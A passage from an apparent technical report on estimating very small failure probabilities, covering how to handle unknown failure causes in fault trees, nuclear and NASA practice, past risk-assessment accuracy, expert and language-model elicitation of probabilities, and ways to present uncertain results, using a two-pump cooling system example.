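Ord and colleagues agree that, for estimates in general, doubt about an analysis should widen the range around its result without raising the result. Doubt would lower a very high probability, but a tiny one has almost no room to fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the pump analysis is unsound. The total drops from 56 to 55 in a million if the system never fails in that case, and rises to about 10,000 in a million if it never works. The argument against raising the result is stronger when analysts have deliberately used cautious inputs, because the true value may then be well below the calculated one. They can correct for that by using realistic inputs, which lowers P(X | A) but leaves the second term in place.

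A harder objection is that P(X | not A) is a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what its value should be, and in the table a tenfold change in this guess can change the answer almost tenfold. The cooling system's 500 successful tests help constrain the guess. A system that failed on 1% of demands would have only a 0.7% chance of passing them all, so the clean record is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. Failure rates near one in 500 fit the record better but add less to the total. If the chance of an unsound analysis was 1% before the tests, the worst possible value of P(X | not A) now gives about 63 in a million instead of 160.

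Tests that could never confirm a failure probability of one in a million can still rule out much of what an unsound analysis might hide, but only for faults that would have shown up in a test. If a fault appears only in a blackout, the engineer may still have to guess.

Critics also worry that the method could inflate any small risk, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil with disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. Similarly, the calculated odds for a lottery ticket could be wrong, but that is no reason to think this ticket is more likely to win than any other. For the pumps, an error could hide a real danger in many ordinary ways, all of which would make the true risk higher than the estimate. The size of the harm also matters. Ord and colleagues would ignore an extra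 one in a million chance of a house fire.

They accept that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the combined estimate would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. As a remedy, they recommend adding independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, there is only a 1% chance that both are unsound.

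### How nuclear analysts handle omissions

Nuclear analysts seldom use this formula. For known omissions, they use screening, in which they show that a missing item is too small to affect the decision. Drouin and colleagues describe qualitative screening, which needs no numbers (an avalanche can't hit a plant in the desert), and quantitative screening, which uses numerical cutoffs. An analyst may leave out an initiating event that happens less than once in 100 million years. An event that happens less than once in a million years may also be left out if its frequency is less than 10% of the core damage frequency from internal causes and it could lead to core damage only if at least two safety trains also failed independently. A flood in the pump room wouldn't qualify for this higher cutoff, because it could stop both pumps at once.

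Small omissions can add up, so there is also a limit on their total. For accident sequences, the omitted sequences should together contribute less than 5% of the core damage frequency for that type of hazard. Without this limit, an analyst could split a large risk into many pieces and omit each one as too small.

Screening rules are easy to misapply. Drouin and colleagues let an analyst leave out a component that is at least 100 times less likely to fail than another part of the same system, if both failures have the same effect. The shared valve sticks once in 100,000 demands and each pump fails once in 1,000, so the valve is 100 times less likely to fail. The rule still doesn't apply, because a stuck valve stops all the water, while one pump's failure leaves the other running. An AI aid that compared only the two failure rates would have wrongly left out the valve.

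If an item is too important to screen out by frequency alone, the analyst can calculate an upper limit on its risk. In this bounding analysis, the analyst has to assume the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood. For a fire, the analyst might assume that any fire in a room destroys everything there, that the sprinklers don't work and that operators never recover the situation. If the risk is still negligible, the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst replaces some of these assumptions with more realistic ones, adds the item to the model, or changes the proposal so that the item no longer matters.

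Analysts can't screen or bound failures that nobody has thought of, so NRC relies on safety margins, defence in depth and monitoring to deal with them. A pump that can deliver twice the water the reactor needs has a safety margin, which helps if analysts miscalculated that need. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that an unforeseen failure of one doesn't cause an accident. Keeping the old backup would protect the plant against unknown faults in the pumps, as long as it doesn't share those faults. NRC staff also ask for less justification when the calculated risk is no more than a tenth of the guideline, which in effect leaves some room for error.

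Analysts usually don't add a number for unknown failures. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), which reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, recommended that where data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what they cannot. An allowance for unknown failures would also have practical drawbacks. It wouldn't tell the owner what to repair, and an owner whose result is close to a limit would be tempted to choose a small one. But without an allowance, the reported total is calculated as if unknown failures had a probability of zero.

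Drouin and colleagues suggest a minimum of one in 100,000 for the combined probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence, even when multiplying their separate probabilities gives a smaller number. The minimum allows for shared causes of error that the model leaves out, such as an operator falling ill during the accident. An engineer could set a similar minimum for an AI aid's results and go below it only with a detailed argument that the failures are independent.

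### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

Some NASA analysts do put a number on what is missing. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, propose that a new spacecraft's calculated risk should be well below the highest risk that NASA would tolerate. They express the missing risk as a multiple of the known risk:

| Type of system | Missing risk as a multiple of known risk |
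|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, and the failure rate has levelled off | 0 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety as the priority | About 1 |
| New, with some of the problems in the next row | About 2 |
| New, with significant time pressure, new technology or tight coupling, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
| New, under extreme time pressure | Up to 9 |

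If the highest tolerable risk is one in 100 and the multiple is 4, the calculated risk must be no more than one in 500. Part of the evidence comes from the launch records of 19 rocket systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28% of their first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* also reports that new rockets had failed more often on early flights than their PRAs predicted, because a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle. It starts from historical flight records instead of a PRA.

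Adding four times the pumps' estimate of 56 in a million to the estimate itself would raise it to about 280 in a million. But Benjamin and colleagues say that their multiples apply only on top of a full PRA, so they would not accept the AI aid's one in a million as a starting point. Applying the same multiple to it would give 5 in a million, while the formula from Ord and colleagues, with 1% for both guesses, gives about 100 in a million. The amount a multiple adds shrinks along with the estimate, which assumes that an analysis that finds less risk has also missed less. Benjamin and colleagues argue that fixing known problems often removes unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, for example, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, and the inspections could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. This may be a good reason for using multiples on rockets,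 which fail fairly often, but the records contain no evidence about systems that fail once in a million uses.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, put the missing causes in the fault tree itself. They connect an event called "unknown failure causes" through an OR gate, and calculate its probability from the total probability that experts would expect for such a system, P_T, and the part that the PRA explains, P_K:

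P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If experienced engineers believe that two-pump systems like this one fail on about 100 demands in a million, and the tree includes the causes of 56 of those failures, the unknown causes account for the other 44. The full method uses probability distributions for both quantities and updates the engineers' belief once the PRA is finished.

The allowance for missing causes depends on P_T, the total probability of failure. For rockets, Everett and Dezfuli note that failure rates have never settled much below one in 200, so a claim of less than about one in 500 for a new design would be hard to believe. They argue that someone with no view of P_T has no grounds for suspecting missing causes. That seems too strong, because an engineer can see that a fault tree omits a shared power supply without knowing how often such systems fail.

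### Past estimates and what happened

Reactor operation provides the longest record for checking PRA estimates. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Lewis and colleagues considered its method sound and a major advance but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The study had understated the risk by treating common-cause failures poorly, but had also overstated it by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the error bounds were too narrow. The study claimed to be right within a factor of five, based on detailed work on two reactors that it extended to 98 others.

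The reviewers disagreed about missing scenarios. Some thought these would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Another reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the level that experience had already ruled out. Six months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By then, the NRC no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable, according to a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group.

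Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five events, depending on how one counts the damaged cores, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), almost all statistical studies have found that nuclear PRAs greatly underestimate accident risk.

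Three accidents are not much data. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the same number of reactor-years would produce three or more accidents about 4% of the time. The study also reported a median rather than a mean. If its factor of five is the error factor of a lognormal distribution, the mean is 1.6 times higher, about one in 12,000, and the observed rate is only about 2.4 times the mean. The study also covered American reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design. The record therefore suggests that the study was too optimistic, but it doesn't show by how much.

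The causes of the accidents may be better evidence of incompleteness than the number of accidents. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts already knew about. At Three Mile Island, the control room instruments didn't give operators enough information to diagnose the problem, a possibility the study hadn't included. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover.

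The study's defenders replied to the 1978 review with operating data. A report for EPRI concluded that the study was at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, also argued from experience that the median could not be too low by more than a factor of four. Both upper limits have held up fairly well, since the later worldwide core-melt rate is almost exactly four times the median. The "most likely" estimate has done much worse. It implies about one core melt in 150,000 reactor-years (the mean divided by 12), and the world had three in a tenth of that time.

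The Space Shuttle's estimates varied far more:

| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle or its crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, when flights began | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, when flights began | About 1 in 100 |
| Contractor's judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Study that made more use of failure data, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| Partial PRAs, 1995 and 1998 | 1 in 131 and 1 in 234 |
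| Full PRAs, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| In hindsight, first nine flights | 1 in 9 |
| In hindsight, next 16 flights | 1 in 10 |

The managers' and engineers' figures and the two hindsight estimates come from a news report posted on collectSPACE, and Benjamin and colleagues compiled the others. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. The full PRAs came close to that average, but NASA made them after both accidents.

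The hindsight figures also come from a PRA, and they may be too high. The Shuttle completed 24 flights safely before the Challenger accident on the 25th, but if the figures were right, it had only about a 7% chance of doing so. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before that accident was about five times what a careful PRA would have calculated at the time.

An analysis can list every scenario and still be badly wrong about one of them. Engineers already knew about the failures that caused both Shuttle accidents: rubber seals could fail in the cold, and foam could break off the fuel tank and hit the Shuttle. But they underestimated the danger, partly because earlier flights had gone well. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and then dropped in steps, mainly after the accidents had revealed what was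 driving it.

### Errors in analyses that an AI system built

The engineer would ideally take P(not A) for the AI aid's fault tree from a measured error rate, but nobody seems to have measured how often AI-built fault trees contain an error that changes a decision. There is plenty of related work. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites tests of language models on hazard analysis and on failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part can fail and what would follow. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for tracking and analysing malfunctions with fault trees.

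Such a rate is also hard to define. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) says that whether leaving out a basic event is worse than using the wrong logic where events combine depends on the system. In the pump example, leaving out the shared valve hides 10 failures in a million, while using an AND gate where the plant needs both pumps hides about 2,000. If the valve stuck once in 100 demands, though, leaving it out would be the worse mistake. A benchmark that counted each mistake as one error would therefore be a poor measure of the risk.

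The closest available measurements come from Ran and colleagues, who altered textbook problems so that the usual formula no longer applied and found failure rates of 3 to 36%. These rates may not carry over to fault trees, but building a tree also involves choosing formulas that fit the case, and a real analysis requires many such choices. With ten independent choices and a 3% chance of error in each, about 26% of analyses would contain at least one error. Some of those errors would be harmless, and a competent reviewer would catch others. Still, an engineer who has not checked an AI-built tree could more easily defend 10% for P(not A) than 1%, and would have no basis for 0.1%.

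Checking lowers P(not A) only to the extent that the checker makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI-built tree has a 10% chance of being unsound. If a second AI system would repeat half of the first one's errors, agreement between them still leaves about a 5% chance that both are wrong. A person who walks through the pump room with the drawings is likely to catch different things, including the shared valve. The engineer can also ask the second system why the first tree might be wrong, instead of asking for another probability. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* cites work on using AI to generate such specific doubts about a safety argument, called "defeaters". The engineer can then check each doubt against the plant.

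## Asking human experts and language models for probabilities

An engineer is guessing when they put the chance of an unsound fault tree at 10%, give a 2% weight to the possibility that the plant needs both pumps, or say that one pump failure in 20 has a shared cause without having counted any. Whether the owner may retire the old backup can depend on these numbers, and they can't be estimated from the plant's test records. Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting them from people with relevant knowledge.

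Asking experts for probabilities makes sense where data are scarce or experts disagree about the model, but it is slow. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model using their method for estimating how much AI helps cybercriminals. An engineer with 500 recorded pump starts should use those records first and ask experts only about what the records don't cover.

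### SSHAC, the nuclear procedure

An earthquake could stop both pumps at once. To include that risk, analysts need the yearly probability of very strong shaking, which may be one in 10,000 or less, but written records at these sites cover only a few centuries. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each questioned panels of experts about earthquakes in the eastern United States and arrived at very different average hazards for the same plants. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated the gap and concluded in 1997 that it came more from how the two studies had used their experts than from the geology.

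The committee's remedy was to give people separate roles. Resource experts supply data, and proponents argue for a particular model. Evaluators judge all the models impartially, including any they invented themselves. Integrators then build a logic tree, in which each branch is a rival model with a weight, and peer reviewers check both the science and the procedure. There are four levels of effort:

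| Level | How the study works |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews published data and models and sets the weights |
| 2 | The team also questions proponents and resource experts individually |
| 3 | The team brings those experts together in workshops to challenge each other's models, and reviewers follow the work throughout |
| 4 | Several evaluators each set their own weights, and a facilitator combines the results |

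The aim is to represent the centre, body and range of informed views, meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and the outer limits. An evaluator therefore has to represent the views that the whole informed community would hold after seeing all the evidence. The experts do not have to agree. In a small version for the pumps, one engineer might argue that shared faults are negligible and another that they dominate, while a third, with no stake in either view, decides how much weight each gets.

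Nobody can check most SSHAC results against earthquakes, because the events are too rare, but physics sometimes allows a partial check. A Level 4 study in the 1990s covered Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for a nuclear waste store. Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, calculated that the ground at the depth of the store could not move horizontally faster than 3.6 metres per second. At probabilities below one in a million per year, the Level 4 study's mean estimate was above that limit. The experts' distributions extended to speeds that the rock would have broken before reaching. The error was on the cautious side, but it came from an elaborate procedure and occurred at the level of probability that the AI aid quotes.

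### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, unlike in SSHAC, the analyst scores the experts by mixing in seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each seed question. For the pumps, a seed question might be how often another plant's pumps failed in their last 10,000 starts.

If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. Write pᵢ for these four shares, sᵢ for the shares that actually occurred and N for the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly:

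calibration = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

With ten seed questions, an expert whose ranges catch every true value, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. An expert who misses four, two high and two low, scores 0.10, and one who misses six in the same even way scores 0.002. The second score, information, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a very spread-out distribution. An expert's weight is proportional to

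calibration × information

and is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Suppose the first expert has an information score of 1, and the one who missed four gave narrower ranges and has a score of 2. Their weights are 73% and 27%. If the second expert had missed six, the weight would have been under 1%, so narrow ranges earn little unless they are also right.

The evidence for the method is fairly good on ordinary quantities. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, took 33 professional studies, set the experts' weights using 80% of the seed questions in each, and tested them on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, as equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions. Robert Clemen,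 a critic of the method, found no clear advantage in a smaller test in 2008.

Seed questions are little help in checking a probability of one in a million. They mostly concern quantities that somebody has measured, and ten of them can barely test a 90% range. Even if an expert's 99.9th percentiles are right, an analyst would need about 1,000 seed questions to expect one true value above them. A good score is still useful because it shows that an expert knows pumps and is honest about ordinary uncertainty, but the expert's tail probabilities remain extrapolations.

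### How far the wording can move an answer

Estimates of the chance of human extinction show the instability most clearly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, included specialists and "superforecasters", who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 5%.

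In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same public sample to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

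The format and the examples both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which one moved the answers. Percentages may have drawn people towards the range from 1 to 99, or people may have anchored on the probabilities in the lightning and president examples. Giving some people the same examples written as percentages would help separate the two effects. The second answer isn't necessarily more accurate, but a method that can produce either number hasn't measured a stable belief.

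The survey asked members of the public, and engineers' answers may shift less. A member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect in the tournament, because the specialists had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are more skilled with probabilities. But an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an answer by a factor of 750.

Skilled forecasters also struggle with probabilities near zero. In the tournament data, five of 157 forecasts of extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and all five came from superforecasters. Superforecasters also gave six of the seven zeros among 163 forecasts for AI, and eight of the ten among 161 for nuclear war. They presumably meant "too small to bother with", but a literal zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Even without the zeros, the 95th percentile of the forecasts for AI extinction, converted to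 yearly risks, was about 490,000 times the 5th.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after four months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, neither specialists nor superforecasters had changed the other group's views much. The researchers also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to forecast rare events.

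The institute has since made tiny probabilities a research problem. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the institute, says that people usually mistakenly ignore a very unlikely event, but tend to give it too much weight when asked to think about it. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. It also began testing new ways of asking for these probabilities, and considered having people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one.

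Morris mentions an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a regulator should treat the second as if it were the first. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, replied that people probably err mostly in one direction, saying 0.001% when they believe something much lower. If so, the rule would be far too cautious. The direction of the error may therefore be as important to find out as its size.

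A good short-term record doesn't settle whose estimates of existential risk to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between accuracy on questions that had already resolved and beliefs about existential risk. Simple rules such as "nothing will change" also did well, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and a forecaster who always said zero would have done well on those.

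### Better ways to put the question

It helps to split the event into parts that experts have some experience of. Few people have a feeling for one in a million, but a maintenance engineer may have a useful opinion on how often a pump fails to start and, when one has failed, how often the other fails too. Multiplying answers of 1 in 1,000 and 5.6% gives 56 in a million, the same as the model with shared faults. The second question also directly addresses the dependence that the AI aid ignored.

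Splitting an estimate into parts introduces its own biases. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of reasons why a car might not start, some with whole branches missing. Both students and experienced mechanics hardly noticed the gaps, and gave far too little extra probability to "all other problems". Presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. Murray and colleagues add that very narrow questions can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broad estimate, and that each expert may imagine a different mechanism. It is worth asking for the total before showing anyone the tree, and then discussing any large difference between that estimate and the tree's total.

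It helps to **ask for "1 in N"** when the answer may be below 1%, because it spares people a string of zeros. But according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". That could shift answers in the same direction as the public survey, since someone who finds "1 in 20" alarming will pick a larger N to express the same mild worry. Frequencies also need a group that the expert can picture. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), cancer specialists found it hard or impossible to imagine 100 patients with a particular combination of features, because the disease was so uncommon. They also disliked a plain scale from 0 to 1, and tended to space their marks along it to look pleasing.

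Pinsent suggests that experts first choose a power of ten and then refine the estimate. This at least makes them decide between one in 100,000 and one in a million before they choose more exact figures.

**Comparing with reference risks** from the same field can expose an estimate that is too low. The engineer could ask whether the whole system is more likely to fail than the shared valve is to stick, which happens once in 100,000 demands. The answer has to be yes, because a stuck valve is enough to stop the water, and an expert who was about to say one in a million will see that this is too low. Reference risks can also bias answers towards their own values, as they may have done in the survey. The list should therefore extend well above and below the plausible range, and a second group should get a different list.

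Murray and colleagues ask experts for bounds before a best guess. They use a four-question format from the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence between 50 and 100% that the range contains the true value. Experts answer alone, discuss the results, and then answer again privately without having to agree.

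Analysts need to be careful when rescaling experts' ranges for tiny probabilities. Suppose an expert's best guess is one in a million, and the expert is 80% sure that the true value lies between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. To compare experts, the protocol normally scales every range linearly to the same confidence level. Scaling this expert's range to 90% would put the lower bound below zero. Scaling it on a logarithmic scale instead, and assuming a lognormal distribution, gives a range from about 1 in 370 million to 1 in 2,700.

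It helps to record the reasons beside each number. In a small test, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of 12 estimates, along with their written explanations, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the expert knew that some values might be false and two of the objections were only that the estimates seemed "a little high". Reasons can also help an engineer investigate disagreements. If four experts say one in a million and a fifth says one in 10,000 because the pumps share a power supply, the engineer can check the power supply.

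### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts give failure probabilities of 1, 1, 1, 10 and 100 in a million. The median is 1 in a million, the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is about 4 in a million, and the ordinary mean is about 23 in a million. The choice of average also mattered in the tournament, where the ordinary mean for the yearly risk of extinction from AI was 22 times the geometric mean, with zeros removed. A single zero would have made the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other answers.

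The median has a good record on ordinary questions. In the tournament, it improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. It works well when the extreme answers are mostly mistakes. For equipment failures, though, the extreme answer may come from the one person who knows about a shared fault, and the median ignores how extreme that answer is. The geometric mean suits experts who are all estimating the same thing with random error. The ordinary mean is the natural choice for an expected loss because it treats each expert as possibly right. But it also lets one careless answer dominate, which is another reason to require written explanations.

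The engineer should also run each expert's pump failure rate through the fault tree before averaging the results, because averaging the rates before squaring them would leave out the state-of-knowledge correlation. Murray and colleagues do something similar by drawing all the inputs for each simulation run from a single expert.

### Language models in the expert's chair

Experts are scarce and slow, so Murray and colleagues also tried replacing them with a language model. They first prompted the model to analyse a test task and judge what an AI system that could solve it would be capable of. In a second prompt, they had it estimate a range, weigh the arguments and check its answer, then give a final probability, a minimum, a maximum and its confidence in that range. They also told the model that it had been overconfident in the past and should avoid round numbers. They ran it with five invented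 profiles, such as a "red team operator" who breaks into companies' systems to test them, and took the arithmetic mean of the five answers.

The prompt asks for each probability in the form "0.XX", with two decimals. This does little harm in its original use, where the three baseline estimates printed in full, for steps of a cyberattack, are 50, 70 and 90%. For the pumps it would be useless. A model that followed the format could express one in a million only as 0.00 or as at least 0.01, which is 10,000 times too high. If four simulated experts wrote 0.00 and the fifth wrote 0.01, the mean would be one in 500. Splitting the event wouldn't help, because each pump's rate of 1 in 1,000 also rounds to 0.00, and so does the product. An engineer who borrows the method should have the model fill in N in "1 in N", and should check that the software downstream doesn't round the probability.

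The validation so far has also covered only ordinary probabilities. The model's estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks that an AI system could solve, responded sensibly to stronger attackers and defenders, and agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. When Murray and colleagues used two different benchmarks of the same skill, the paired estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. A gap of that size is reassuring for a probability of 50%, but for the pumps it would be 36,000 times the probability being estimated.

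Jackson and colleagues accept that language models' estimates can be coherent and point in the right direction, but consider their absolute accuracy unproven. The two human groups disagreed with each other, so a model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it is accurate. They also warn that it is circular to have a language model estimate the risks of language models. The engineer faces a milder form of this problem when asking one AI system to judge another's fault tree, since both may have learned from the same documents that redundant pumps fail about once in a million demands.

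Language models now forecast everyday events fairly well. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Newer models may well do better. But forecasting contests contain few questions with tiny probabilities, and the Brier score, which many comparisons use, barely changes with errors in probabilities near zero.

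### Forecasts with a spread

A model can also forecast a distribution instead of one number. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), a small language model reads a question and another model's forecast, then produces a mixture of five beta distributions over the event's probability. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance represents how unsure the model is about that forecast.

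The model can't learn from outcomes alone how wide to make the distribution. Beta distributions with parameters (30, 20) and (3, 2) have standard deviations of 7 and 20 percentage points, but both have a mean of 60%, so they receive the same score whether or not the event happens. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the model to match the spread of human forecasts. They used 11,355 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket and tested on the latest 1,614. The corrected forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from rival methods, and the variance predicted errors better than the confidence models stated in words.

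For tiny probabilities, the method has two weaknesses. The human forecasts come in 100 bins, each one percentage point wide, so one in a million and one in 200 fall in the same bin. And the variance of a probability cannot exceed its mean, so a forecast of one in a million has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 percentage points, which looks like near certainty even if the true value could be 1,000 times higher. The spread also reflects human disagreement (or, for Polymarket, how much the price moved over time), so if everyone overlooks the shared power supply, the distribution will be narrow and wrong.

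### Many runs are not many experts

It is easy to ask one language model the same question 100 times. Suppose the answers centre on one in a million and typically differ from it by a factor of two. The average on a logarithmic scale then has a standard error of only about 7%. That figure reflects only the variation between runs, which all use the same weights and training data. If the model tends to leave out shared faults, another 900 runs will reduce the standard error without correcting that bias.

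Given the correlation that Spiro found, the formula for averaging correlated errors makes three models from different companies equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred such models equivalent to only 1.3. The real overlap may be smaller, but runs of a single model presumably have more in common than models from different companies. Expert profiles may vary which arguments the model brings up, which can help find failure causes, but they don't give the model the experience of another expert.

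The engineer can measure the overlap with Cooke's seed questions, which should come from the plant's unpublished records because a model may have memorized public failure data. Each run estimates, say, 50 known failure rates. The engineer then calculates each error in powers of ten and checks whether the runs err in the same direction on the same questions. If they do, all the runs, whatever their profiles, should count as one expert on the panel. A maintenance engineer who has repaired these pumps would be a much better second member than the same model with a different profile.

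## Writing the statement that the reader will see

The engineer now has several figures for the same two pumps. They range from the AI aid's one in a million, through a best estimate of 56 in a million, to 6,000 in a million, the limit that testing alone supports. The plant's owner, who has to decide whether to retire the old backup, may read only one paragraph or one number about them.

### Forms that a result can take

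| Form | Pump example | What it asserts | Uncertainty it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 56 in a million | How often the event happens, if the analysis is right | Randomness alone, with well-known inputs |
| Mean with 90% range | 56 in a million (1.9 to 200) | Also how far the inputs could move the figure | Parameter uncertainty |
| Interval | 17 to 110 in a million | Limits, with no view on where between them the answer lies | Inputs or models that nobody can defend weights for |
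| Probability box | A 76 to 98% chance that the true figure is below 100 in a million | Limits on a whole distribution | Parameter and model uncertainty together |
| Separate results | 56 in a million if one pump is enough, 2,000 if the plant needs both | What follows from each model, but not which is right | Model uncertainty |
| Order-of-magnitude band | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Roughly the right power of ten | Thin evidence of any kind |
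| Likelihood word with a confidence rating | "Exceptionally unlikely (low confidence)" | A range of probabilities and, separately, how good the evidence is | Evidence of mixed quality |
| No number | "Floods: not estimated" | That the risk exists and the analysis does not cover it | Completeness uncertainty and deep uncertainty |

The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) ranks ways of expressing uncertainty by precision, from a full probability distribution down to a flat denial that any uncertainty exists. It also distinguishes direct uncertainty, about the figure itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. The range from 1.9 to 200 in a million expresses direct uncertainty. No range around the 56 can express indirect uncertainty, which needs a statement such as "Nobody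 has compared the fault tree with the plant's drawings."

Mixing up the size of a risk with the strength of the evidence for it confuses people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category because the evidence that they cause cancer is equally convincing, and many people took this to mean that they are equally dangerous. A label such as "high reliability" on the pumps would be a bad idea because it could describe either the pumps or the analysis.

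**Intervals and probability boxes** let the engineer avoid choosing weights, but an interval can be very wide. If the engineer assumes nothing about how the two pumps' failures are related, the chance that both fail is between zero and 1 in 1,000, the failure probability of one pump.

A probability box, or p-box, keeps the distribution for the pump failure rate and leaves open only the share of failures with a common cause. The engineer calculates the system's distribution twice, once with a share of 1% and once with 10%, and draws each as a cumulative curve. For any value, the curve gives the chance that the true failure probability is lower. Shares between 1% and 10% give curves between these two, and the space between the two curves is the box. The chance that the true failure probability is below 100 in a million is 98% with the 1% share and 76% with the 10% share. The chances that it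 is below the aid's figure of one in a million are 17% and 0.5%, so the aid's figure is probably too low whichever share is right. However, the box gives no single expected loss. If a failure costs $10 billion, the expected loss is between $170,000 and about $1.1 million per demand, and the owner still has to choose how to act on that range.

**Order-of-magnitude bands** are the main way that *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), a framework for general-purpose AI systems, expresses likelihood. Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood levels, most of them a factor of ten wide. The bands are meant to prevent false precision about events with no track record. For each scenario, assessors must also record their main assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, known biases, and how much the estimate would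 change if a critical assumption changed. If team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and then use the highest estimate that remains. Using the highest estimate is more cautious than the nuclear practice of comparing means, but it makes the results harder to use in a cost calculation.

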